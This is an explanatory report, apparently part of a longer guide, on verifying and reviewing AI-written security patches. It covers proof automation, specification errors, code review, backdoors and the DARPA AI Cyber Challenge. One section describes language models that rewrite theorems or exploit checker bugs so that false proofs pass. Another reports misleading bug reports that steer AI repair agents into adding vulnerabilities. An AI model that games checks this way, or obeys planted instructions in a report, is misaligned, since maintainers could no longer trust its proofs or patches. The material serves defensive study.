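seL4, a small operating system kernel, is the standard example of full correctness. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), its proofs establish that the C code matches a formal specification and never crashes, and later ones cover confidentiality and integrity. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, give its size as 8,700 lines of C, with about 200,000 lines of proof. The original proofs took about 20 person-years.

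Kleppmann calculates that this comes to 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work per line of code. At that rate, verifying the 1.8-million-line program in Contrast Security's example would take about 4,100 person-years.

Proving a patch correct takes far less work when the program is already verified, but the patch's author has to repair any proof that depended on the old code.

### How well AI systems write proofs

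AI systems now write many proofs that once needed specialists. Dafny and Verus, which verifies Rust code, are more automatic than proof assistants. The programmer adds specifications and hints to the code, and a solver tries to prove that the code meets the specifications. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs in which a model has to supply the missing hints. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that the success rate rose from 68 percent with Claude 3 Opus in June 2024 to 89 percent with Claude Opus 4.1. It also tests models on a harder task, writing both the code and the proof for a given specification.

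Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAIN*, tested AI agents on theorems from real Rocq projects, removing the proof of one theorem at a time and leaving the rest of the project in place. Their agent, RAIN, searches the project for useful results, writes a complete proof, runs the checker and uses any errors it reports to revise the proof.

| Task | Size | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supply proof hints in Dafny | 782 programs | 89% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
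| Write code and proof from a specification | 12,504 specifications | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean |
| Prove seL4 theorems in Isabelle | 660 theorems | 52% (a small model that can run locally) |
| Prove theorems from Rocq projects | 100 theorems | 90% per attempt (RAIN with DeepSeek-v4-flash), 95% (Codex with GPT-5.4) |

Progress on seL4 has been quick too. In the best earlier result that Zhang and colleagues cite, GPT-4 proved 27 percent of a different selection of 340 theorems. Their model has only 7 billion parameters and writes each proof in one go, without feedback from Isabelle, so its 52 percent is probably well below what a large model working as an agent could achieve.

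RAIN also succeeded in 93 percent of its attempts to prove theorems from Parcas, a project that first appeared online a month after the model's release, so memory of published proofs doesn't explain its results. An attempt cost about 1.4 cents on average with DeepSeek-v4-flash and 52 cents with GPT-5.4, counting only theorems that both RAIN and the agent it was compared with could prove.

These figures are for individual theorems, not whole programs. People had already chosen the specifications and divided the work into theorems, and most of the theorems were easy. For 89 of the 100, the human proof had 30 steps or fewer. RAIN proved 9 of the other 11 at least once in ten attempts, but less reliably than the shorter ones. Zhou and colleagues also cite a system for seL4 that proved 77 percent of theorems overall, but only about 20 percent of those whose human proofs were longer than ten lines.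 A single unproved step can leave the main result unproved, so even with a 94 percent success rate after ten attempts, people still have to do some of the hardest work.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) notes that earlier benchmarks also leave out almost all programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory, a difficult kind of code. It gives Claude Code a whole theorem about such code to prove, without any special tools for proofs.

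Some AI-written proofs cover complete programs. In *Lean*, De Moura (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean and proved the Lean version correct. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translate production cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and have AI systems prove that the code matches a mathematical specification.

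The work closest to checking a patch is *Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs* (2025). A model proposes a change to a suspicious line, and the system accepts it only if Dafny proves that the whole program meets its specification. The model gets up to three attempts per line. A patch that only stops one bad input can't pass, but the method assumes that the program contains a single bug and already has a correct specification. Most programs that need security patches have no formal specification.

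### Wrong and weak specifications

A proof shows that code matches a specification, but the specification may itself be wrong. Symbolic Software found such a mistake in libcrux, a partly verified cryptography library. The mistake was in its specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on encryption keys. One step of ML-KEM multiplies a number by 3329 ÷ 2ᵈ and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. Rounding correctly means adding half the divisor, here half of 2ᵈ, before dividing. The specification instead added 1664, which is right for a neighbouring function that divides by 3329. With d = 1, it turned 0 into 832 instead of 0.

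The program itself used the right formula. A completed proof would have exposed the mismatch, because correct code can't satisfy a wrong formula, but the build accepted that part of the proof without checking it. The mistake lasted from August 2024 to February 2026. Another file contained the false supporting statement that 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4095, always fit in one bit. The build skipped that check too, although the project's status page listed the file as fully verified.

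Symbolic Software was in an open dispute with the library's developers, but anyone can confirm the arithmetic by hand. Bhargavan (2026) gives the developers' side in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, writing that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that the project accepts a change only after all the code passes verification. Symbolic Software found no automated setting that turned the slow checks on. A user who relies on a proof should therefore run the complete check rather than rely on a status page.

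A specification can also be too weak. One of the main theorems about lean-zip, the AI-written Lean version of zlib, is that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This guarantee is useful, but a program that never compressed anything would also satisfy it. The theorem also covers only files made by lean-zip's own compressor, while an attacker would send a malformed file from somewhere else.

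In the worst case, a specification is vacuous, meaning that every program satisfies it. For example, a theorem about photographs whose length byte is both above 64 and below 10 is true of any patch, because no such photograph exists.

The photograph reader's specification has a subtler gap. It limits how much the program writes but not how much it reads. Suppose a file gives the name's length as 60 but ends after 10 bytes of the name. The corrected patch copies 60 bytes, which fit into `name`, but the last 50 come from memory beyond the file's data. If the program then displays the name, it may reveal private data. The proof is still valid because the specification doesn't limit reads.

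### Fuzzing a verified program

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip in April 2026. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know that the code was verified, and had it attack the program over a weekend. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with sanitizers and other analysis tools, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand.

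Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code in almost 106 million runs, but it did find two other flaws. The part of the program that reads ZIP archives had no theorems, and it accepted the stated size of a file's contents without checking it. A 156-byte archive with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other flaw was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To reserve memory for n bytes, the runtime added 24 to n. If n was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read far more data into them. Every version of Lean up to then had the flaw. The proofs had assumed that the runtime was correct.

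Verified programs have shown this pattern before. The same account cites a 2011 study that tested CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, and found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisations. Bhargavan reports similar experience with HACL*, a cryptography library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. Over nine years, users found bugs most often in its 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, and the developers twice found mistakes in specifications. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs.

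Verification narrows the area testers have to examine, but it doesn't remove the need for testing. A dishonest author can still deliberately put a flaw just outside the verified part. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) uses the title phrase to mean verification that covers less than it appears to.

A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler and the processor behave as expected. Side channels are a common problem here. If a program takes slightly longer when a bit of a secret key is 1, an attacker who times it may be able to work out the key. Programmers avoid this by writing code that does the same work whatever the key is, but Bhargavan notes that optimizing compilers can turn this back into code that branches on the secret. The program still gives the right answers, so a proof that its results are correct remains valid. His company doesn't claim a proof of side-channel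 resistance for the compiled libcrux.

Developers can sometimes choose which tools to trust. A June presentation (Lean, 2026) describes SampCert, a verified component of an Amazon service that adds random noise to data to protect privacy. SampCert's developers wrote their own tool to turn the Lean code into a working program, so they have to trust that tool instead of Lean's compiler.

### Proofs that fool the checker

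Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that a language model may rewrite a statement into one that is easier to prove without showing that the two are equivalent. Zhou and colleagues guard against this by recording the theorem before the agent starts and rejecting the proof if the theorem has changed. They also reject commands that skip a proof, which Rocq would otherwise allow, and new axioms, which are statements the checker accepts without proof.

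Kleppmann's view that it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker now seems too optimistic. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics, that exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. It also passed nanoda, a separately written checker, through an unrelated bug, according to the postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The nanoda developer had fixed that bug a week before someone reported the one in Lean, and Lean's developers proposed a fix an hour after the report. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, said "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are good at exploiting such bugs, as quoted by Openwall (2026).

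Less than a week earlier, Lean (2026) had released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug could be exploited only if malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel.

A proof assistant can also accept a false proof when it trusts code outside its kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. An optional command lets a proof use the results of compiled code, so the researchers could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. From that contradiction they could prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. However, Lean listed the command as an extra axiom, so anyone who checked the proof's axioms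 could see that it relied on the compiler.

Someone who makes an honest mistake in a proof is very unlikely to trigger a bug like these. An AI system that tries everything until the checker accepts something is more likely to find one, and an attacker may look for one deliberately. A maintainer who receives a proof from an untrusted source should check it in a separate process, read the list of axioms, and use up-to-date versions of two independently written checkers. Independence matters because another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug in a part copied from Lean's kernel.

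### When an AI system also writes the specification

*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system that studies a code base, writes specifications for it and proves theorems about it, with almost no human work. The system proved more than 1,200 theorems about three real code bases and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are easy to confirm, but the number of theorems is little evidence of safety unless someone has judged what the theorems state.

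Models are not yet reliable at writing specifications. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites results from VERINA, a benchmark of 189 Lean tasks. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, wrote correct code for 72.6 percent of the tasks and a correct specification for 52.3 percent, and completed the whole proof for 4.9 percent. Newer models write proofs much better, so the specification may soon be the weakest part. The paper also describes Clover, a tool that checks whether the code, its formal specification and its description in ordinary language are consistent. This catches some weak specifications, but if one model wrote all three, they may all contain the same mistake.

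A person therefore has to read the specification, which is usually much shorter than the proof. Readers can miss errors, such as the wrong number in libcrux, but they can also test the specification. Trying the value 0 would have exposed that error immediately.

The vulnerable version of the program is particularly useful for testing a specification, because the maintainer already has it and knows it should fail. If it satisfies the specification, the specification doesn't cover the flaw. The maintainer can then try deliberately bad patches, such as one that deletes the feature. If any of them can still be proved correct, the specification is too weak. A specification that passes these tests may still have other gaps.

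### Will verified software become common?

Kleppmann expects AI to bring verification into ordinary software development, because proofs will become much cheaper and people will need a way to trust AI-written code without reading it. He accepts that the hard part will then be writing the specification, but argues that this is far quicker than writing the proof by hand. The falling cost of proofs supports his prediction, at least for new components with a clear purpose, such as those for compression and cryptography.

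Others doubt that this will extend to most existing software. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) argues that rigid specification languages hold verification back, and that memory safety in C is hard for traditional tools to verify because it depends on interactions among many functions. It proposes having language models reason about memory safety in ordinary language instead. This would make specifications easier to write, but the user would have to trust the model's reasoning, which gives up the main advantage of a machine-checked proof.

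Several of the successes also involved code that wasn't written in C. One, lean-zip, is a new program written in Lean, and Lean's presentation describes a Rust rewrite of SymCrypt, Microsoft's main cryptography library. A maintainer with a vulnerability in an old C program usually can't wait for a rewrite.

The objection about specifications is weaker for memory errors, because the same rule against out-of-bounds reads and writes applies to every C program. It is stronger for flaws such as one customer seeing another's invoices, where someone has to write down who may see what. The AI patch for PHP's `range` function rejected valid calls, but it would still have passed a proof of memory safety. Regression verification could have caught the error for mixed endpoints that the old version handled correctly. For the call that crashed the old version, someone still had to specify the list that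 PHP should return.

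## Reviewing a patch for flaws that tests do not reach, including deliberate ones

Tests and proofs check only the behaviour that someone thought to specify. A person reading a patch can object to a line that has no good reason to be there, even if no test reaches it. This makes review the main defence against a backdoor like the one in the photograph reader, where one extra line turned off all checks for a camera name that only the writer knew.

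### How to review a patch

A reviewer should first write down what the patch is supposed to do, using the PoC and the maintainers' account of the flaw rather than the patch writer's description. The reviewer then reads the diff, which lists the lines the patch adds and removes, and follows the changed code into the rest of the program.

| Step | What it could reveal in the photograph reader |
|---|---|
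| Read every changed line, including those in tests and build scripts | The patch deletes the code that reads camera names |
| Trace each value back to its source | The length is a signed number, so a byte of 200 becomes −56 |
| Look at the callers of the changed function and at similar functions | The code for the lens's name has the same overflow |
| Ask what each added line is for | A length check has no reason to compare the camera's name with a fixed string |
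| Look for changes beyond the stated purpose | The patch also alters the way the program reads dates |

If the purpose of a line is unclear, the reviewer can delete it and run the PoC and the tests again. If the results don't change, the writer should explain the line or remove it.

### How often people find security flaws

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) describes an online experiment in which 146 developers reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a Java program for managing employees' holidays. The change contained one of two security flaws, and the researchers did not mention security beforehand.

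One flaw was SQL injection, in which text from a user becomes part of a database command. Of the 80 developers who received this version, 52 (65 percent) found the flaw. The other flaw, a missing check on a quantity that the user supplied, had the same underlying cause, but only 14 of 66 developers (21 percent) found it. Developers who found the SQL injection said most often that it was common and easy to notice.

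In *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), the researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind. Many who had missed it now found it.

*Less is More* (2022) tested how instructions affected 150 developers' ability to find security flaws in code review. They reviewed 160 lines of Java that could write a user's password to a log file and that relied on MD5, an outdated cryptographic function. Asking reviewers to focus on security raised detection eightfold. Adding a security checklist brought no further significant improvement, even when the list contained only items relevant to the change. A maintainer can therefore get much of the benefit without a checklist, by telling reviewers to look for security flaws.

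These rates may not hold for real projects. The volunteers had nothing at stake and didn't know the code, but the code was short and self-contained. In both experiments, the flaws were ordinary mistakes that nobody had tried to disguise.

### AI reviewers

In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), who work at Airbnb, tested AI reviewers on real flaws in the company's code. They collected 40 pull requests that had each introduced a vulnerability, which Airbnb later confirmed and fixed. The AI reviewers received the same instructions as Airbnb's live review system, with no hint that anything was wrong. In a second test, the AI reviewers searched the code as it stood just before a fix, starting from a list of files.

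| Model | Found in the pull request that introduced the flaw (40 cases) | Found in the existing code (49 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

GPT-5.5 caught 52.5 percent of the flaws, but with only 40 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 38 to 67 percent. GPT-5.5 also judged whether its own findings matched the known flaws. Still, a reviewer that catches half of these flaws is useful, because they were probably harder to spot than most, having all got past the checks Airbnb used at the time.

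The models missed some flaws through lack of effort. Opus 4.7 opened no files for 12 of the 40 pull requests, mostly small ones such as one-line parameter changes. They missed others by stopping too early. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both noticed code that bypassed the usual authorisation. Sonnet called it unconventional, while GPT-5.5 worked out that anyone could use it to perform a privileged operation on behalf of any user. The models were also instructed to miss theoretical problems rather than raise false alarms, which may have reduced the number of flaws they found.

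Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did not measure false alarms, but other studies found many. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports high false discovery rates for AI tools on large, current projects. Older static analysis tools often produced many more warnings, most of them false. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), three models running on a local server scanned 224 files and produced many false alarms, with very low accuracy.

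AI reviewers can also invent a reason to reject good code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), five models judged whether short programs met their requirements. When they rejected a correct program, they usually described a plausible failure that could not happen, rather than objecting to style. A maintainer can filter out many of these objections by asking the AI reviewer for an input that shows the failure, then running the code on that input.

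Adding more AI reviewers is no substitute for that test. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a supposed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that would have let attackers decrypt messages by watching how the program responded to malformed ones. More than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, unanimously endorsed it, but a single test showed that the flaw did not exist.

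### Whether a second reviewer makes the same mistakes

GPT-5.5 missed 47.5 percent of flaws on Airbnb's pull requests. Adding a second reviewer with the same miss rate would cut the share missed to about 23 percent (0.475 × 0.475) if the two reviewers' misses were independent, but would not help if they always missed the same flaws. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI writer and an AI reviewer from the same model family are closer to the second case, because they share training data and blind spots.

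*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, were more likely to make the same errors. But more accurate models were also more likely to make the same errors as each other, so using a different developer's model to review a patch may help less as models improve.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested the effect on review directly. A model recorded as Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them in a new session, as did GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

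Two reviews by the original model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by it and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence from the original model. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

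This is modest evidence for using a different model, provided it is a strong one. Most of the planted errors were not security flaws, and Song acknowledges gaps in the records of the same-model reviews.

### Why a deliberate flaw is a different problem

A few random tests may reveal an honest mistake, as they would the signed-number mistake, because nobody designed it to get past them. Someone planting a backdoor can choose a trigger that the tests won't contain, run the same tests as the maintainer and submit the patch only if it passes.

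Suppose a backdoor opens only when the input contains one particular 64-bit value. The time needed to try every value at 10,000 runs a second is

2⁶⁴ ÷ 10,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁵ seconds ≈ 58 million years

On average, a tester would find the trigger value halfway through the search, after 29 million years. A clean fuzzing run is almost no evidence that such a trigger is absent, because it bounds only the chance of failure on inputs like those the fuzzer generates.

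Guided fuzzing can do much better in some programs. If the program compares the value one byte at a time, and the fuzzer can detect that each correct byte takes it further into the code, it needs at most 256 attempts per byte, or 2,048 in total. Some fuzzers also read the values that a program compares with its input and try those. But if every wrong value looks the same to the fuzzer, it has to guess as before.

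A fuzzer can trigger a backdoor without detecting it, because a backdoor may let an attacker in without causing a crash. The fuzzer therefore also needs an oracle that recognises unauthorised access. *ROSA* (2025) describes a fuzzer with such an oracle, which detected all 17 backdoors in its test set, ten of them artificial, in an hour and a half on average.

*Not In My Git Yard* (2026) presents Lily, a tool that checks new versions of a program for backdoors. It fuzzes the new version and looks for unusual system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. If the old version doesn't make the same calls on the same input, Lily reports a possible backdoor, along with the input and the lines of code involved. A reviewer can then read a few lines instead of the whole release. Like any fuzzer, Lily has to generate an input that triggers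 the backdoor, and it can't detect a flaw that leaves the system calls unchanged.

A reviewer can spot a flaw by reading the suspicious line, without finding what triggers it, but two well-known cases show how much this depends on what people read.

### The "hypocrite commits" to Linux

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches, which they called "hypocrite commits", to the Linux kernel to test whether its reviewers would notice. According to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, they sent five patches from two accounts under false names. Three contained real bugs. Another was an ordinary fix that they sent from the wrong account, and the fifth turned out to be valid because the researchers made a mistake while adding the flaw.

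Maintainers rejected all three, though not always because of the planted bugs. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later reviewed the university's submissions and found that no deliberately buggy code had reached the main kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

Three rejections out of three are weak evidence of how well kernel review works. The true acceptance rate for such patches could still be as high as 63 percent. Also, a reviewer who rejects a flawed patch for a reason other than the flaw might accept a tidier version that still contains it.

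The affair became a scandal in April 2021, when Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, objected to new patches from a separate project at the university. He asked the community to stop accepting the university's patches and to review its earlier ones. The university had sent nearly 400 since 2018, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*. The Linux Technical Advisory Board judged that most of the university's other patches were submitted in good faith.

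*The Linux Kernel Team May Not Be Entirely Happy* (Das, 2021) describes the experiment as a breach of trust because the researchers had not consulted the maintainers or asked permission. Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter* lists further objections: the project seemed to have little or no outside oversight, wasted developers' time and may have put the kernel's security at risk. The university's team apologised and called the project "inappropriately designed".

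Warning the reviewers would have skewed the study, since reviewers who expect a planted flaw will look harder. But the researchers could have asked the kernel's leaders for permission without telling the individual reviewers, and arranged for someone to block any flawed patch before release. Companies use similar arrangements to test their own security.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use the compression library XZ Utils. In late 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending the project small, legitimate patches. According to the timeline in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025), Jia Tan wrote more than 500 patches across several projects and gradually gained control of XZ Utils, while the lead maintainer came under sustained pressure on the mailing list.

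In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released versions of XZ Utils with a backdoor. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* that an attacker could run commands on affected servers through the remote-login program SSH without logging in.

Ordinary code review was unlikely to find the malicious code. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that the code was in test files and that altered build scripts put it into the finished library. The test files were binary data, which people can't read like source code. Part of the build script was only in the archive that distributions downloaded, not in the public repository. The usual safeguard of a second maintainer did not help because the trusted maintainer was the attacker.

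Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while measuring a database's performance. He noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than they should and using too much processor time. He also remembered odd warnings from a memory checker a few weeks earlier. He traced both to XZ Utils and published a warning at the end of March, before the backdoored versions had spread much beyond test and development releases of Linux distributions.

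AI systems may be able to find this sort of backdoor by comparing compiled programs. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 examined summaries of the differences between clean and compromised versions of a compiled library and marked the change as malicious. GPT-5 mini missed it when working from its own summaries. This is a single famous case that may have been described in the models' training data, so it is weak evidence of how they would do on a new backdoor.

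### AI patches that work but are vulnerable

AI systems also write patches that fix the reported bug and pass every test but contain a vulnerability. Peng, Song and colleagues (2026) call these patches "functionally correct yet vulnerable" in *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*. They used SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs, mostly unrelated to security, from Python projects.

When nobody steered the models, between 4.3 percent (Claude Sonnet 4) and 6.0 percent (Qwen3-Coder) of the patches that passed the tests contained a security weakness, according to the study's web page, also titled *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*. Both models are from 2025. Some weaknesses may have come from the surrounding code or from habits that the human developers shared, so it is important to compare the models' patches with human ones. In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025), an older model, Llama 3.3, introduced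 substantially more new vulnerabilities than the developers did when fixing the same issues.

Suppose 5 percent of test-passing patches are vulnerable, and an AI reviewer catches 52.5 percent of those while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the good ones. Of 1,000 patches, it would flag 121, about 26 of them correctly. Of the 879 it accepts, 24 (2.7 percent) would still be vulnerable. The review would roughly halve the risk, but someone would have to sort through nearly four false alarms for each real flaw it caught.

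The rate is much higher on tasks where security mistakes are easy to make. The benchmark SusVibes uses tasks on which human programmers had also introduced vulnerabilities. In conference slides on the benchmark, Zhao reports that the best agent produced working code for 57 percent of tasks but secure code for only 11.8 percent, so 79.3 percent of its working solutions were insecure. Telling the models which kinds of weakness to avoid improved security by about 3 percentage points, but sometimes reduced the share of tasks with working code by up to 7 points.

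### Patches steered by misleading bug reports

Many AI repair systems start from a bug report, which a stranger may have written. Researchers have tested such systems on reports that describe a real bug but also contain misleading details that lead the system to add a vulnerability.

*Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests 750 such reports, based on 150 real bugs, on an agent with three different models. *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier method with several agents. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) covers 51 reports with a wider range of aims, including wasting the project's resources.

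| Study | What it measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trad and colleagues | Attempts that gave a test-passing patch with the intended flaw | 51.7% on average |
| Chen and colleagues | Test-passing patches that were vulnerable | Up to 91% |
| Peng and colleagues | Attempts that exposed private information, with GPT-5 mini and OpenHands | 40.7% |
| *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* | Reports that led to a harmful patch | 90.2% |

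The rates measure different things, and each depends on how the researchers chose their reports. For example, Trad and colleagues kept only reports that had already worked on another AI system. That raises the success rate, but an attacker could select reports in the same way.

A more capable model was not safer. Trad and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the 206 reports that had worked against all three other models. In 85.4 percent of cases, it wrote a patch that passed the tests but contained the flaw. The researchers suggest that models which follow instructions better may also follow harmful ones better.

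The team then tried several ways to detect the attacks. Two static analysis tools examined the patches, and four AI models acted as judges.

| What the detector examined | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The patch, using static analysis tools | 39.4% |
| The patch and the tools' results, using an AI judge | 55.4% |
| The bug report, using an AI judge with a list of warning signs | 62.3% |
| The report, the patch and the tools' results, using an AI judge | 65.9% |

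The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.8 percent with all three kinds of evidence. The team used GPT-5.4 to sort 600 missed attacks by cause and checked a sample by hand. In 359 cases, the judge had accepted the suspicious code as part of an ordinary fix or feature. In another 161, it had looked for an explicit sign of malicious intent and found none.

A reviewer should therefore ask whether the fix needs the added code, rather than whether the request sounds malicious. Comparing the patch with the report isn't enough, because the report may include a request for the harmful code. It is safer for a maintainer to confirm the bug, write a new description of it, and give the AI system only that description and the proof of concept.

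Another defence is to keep a test for every vulnerability the project has fixed. Of 14 misleading reports designed to bring back an old flaw, 13 succeeded. A test containing the original PoC should catch most such patches. Telling the AI system to write secure code helps less. In one of Peng and colleagues' experiments, a safety instruction reduced Kimi-K2's rate of vulnerable patches from 54.2 to 43.3 percent. The rate was 0.8 percent when the report was not misleading.

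### What reduces the risk

Reviewers can more easily ask what each line is for when a patch is small and has a single purpose. For example, an unrelated comparison stands out in a three-line length check. But no study here measures how much this helps, and Opus 4.7 failed to investigate one-line changes, which shows that a reviewer can dismiss a small patch too quickly. Two changes that each look harmless can also create a vulnerability together. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri had to leave such cases out of their test because neither change caused the vulnerability alone. A project should therefore also review all the changes in a release together, including those to test data and build scripts.

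Song's experiment, which used planted errors rather than backdoors, gives direct but limited evidence for using independent reviewers. Independence matters more if the writer is dishonest, since a reviewer who shares the writer's aims has no reason to report a deliberate flaw. The XZ Utils case is a reason to require approval from someone who doesn't answer to the writer, even when the writer is a trusted maintainer.

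Comparing several independent patches could expose a backdoor that only one of them contains. Most of the evidence so far concerns unintentional mistakes, and systems often fail on the same tasks. Trad and colleagues' results suggest that a misleading report makes this problem worse. If the three models had failed independently, about 103 of the 750 reports would have misled all of them, but 206 did. Some of that overlap arose because the same bugs were easy or hard for every model to fix. Still, the three patches would have shared a vulnerability for more than a quarter of the reports. Comparison works best when the patches come from different models and from separately written descriptions of the bug.

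A reproducible build lets anyone compile the same source and get the same program, byte for byte. If the result differs from the program a project distributes, someone may have tampered with the distributed copy. This check can reveal tampering during the build, but not malicious code already in the source. Rebuilding XZ Utils from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing the archive with the public repository would have revealed the extra build script, though reviewers would still have had to recognise it as malicious among the ordinary differences between the two. Lins and colleagues discuss defences for each stage of the attack, but there seem to be no measured detection rates for reproducible builds.

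There appears to be no confirmed public case of an AI system putting a backdoor into a real project's patch without anyone steering it to. In the experiments with misleading reports, people supplied the harmful idea, and the flaws in unsteered patches look like ordinary mistakes. This is weak reassurance, because it is rarely possible to tell from the code whether a flaw was deliberate, and nobody can count the backdoors that reviewers have missed. The XZ Utils backdoor was publicly available for about five weeks before Freund noticed the slow logins.

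## How working systems combine the checks, and what checking costs

No single check catches all false reports, incomplete fixes and backdoors, so working systems combine several. The largest public test of such systems was the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven finalist systems, from an original field of 42 teams, worked for about 143 hours without human help. They searched copies of real open-source C and Java programs, where the organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, and tried to patch what they found.

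Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real vulnerabilities, 6 in C and 12 in Java, and supplied 11 patches for them. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*, count 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. Their team includes organisers and finalists, which gave them access to the competition's data but also an interest in its reputation.

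The competition defined "vulnerability" broadly, counting any crash that an input could cause through a supplied harness. Of the 15 real Java flaws that Zhang, Park and colleagues list, 14 make the program run out of memory or stack space. Some of these may let an attacker interrupt a service, but a maintainer would still have to decide which ones matter, as with the harness crash in the photograph reader.

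### How the organisers scored a patch

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives up to 2 points for a proof of concept (PoC) that reproduces and up to 6 for a patch. Each value falls steadily to half by the deadline. To test a patch, the organisers collected every PoC for that vulnerability from all seven teams and added their own. The patch scored only if it stopped all of them and passed the functional tests, which could include new ones the organisers had written.

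This is a stronger test than running one PoC, because a rival's input may reach the flaw by a route that the patch's author never saw. But the teams wrote these inputs to crash the original program, not to get around a particular patch. An attacker who reads the patch, like the exploitation agent in P2Patch, can test it more thoroughly. Zhang, Park and colleagues suggest that a future competition could have systems attack each other's patches.

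The rules also banned several ways of passing without fixing anything. A patch could not change the harness or the tests, or stop the sanitizer from detecting the error. DARPA also excluded "superman defenses", such as fixing a double free (releasing the same memory twice) by deleting every call that frees memory.

Inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score. If r is the share of a team's counted submissions on a challenge that were accurate, the organisers multiplied its score for that challenge by

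1 − (1 − r)⁴

In DARPA's contest, the penalty for wrong submissions took almost nothing from a team that was right 90 percent of the time. A team that was right 50 percent of the time lost about 6 percent of its score, and one that was right 25 percent of the time lost 32 percent. DARPA wanted to discourage guessing while leaving room for experiments, so the penalty is much lighter than the burden on a maintainer would be if half of all incoming patches were wrong. It still decided second place. RoboDuck had about 227 points before penalties and Buttercup had 220, but RoboDuck lost 16.3 points and finished third, winning $1.5 million instead of $3 million.

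### Which checks each system ran

All seven systems built each patch and ran at least one PoC on it before submitting, except for the few patches they wrote without a PoC. They differed in what else they ran.

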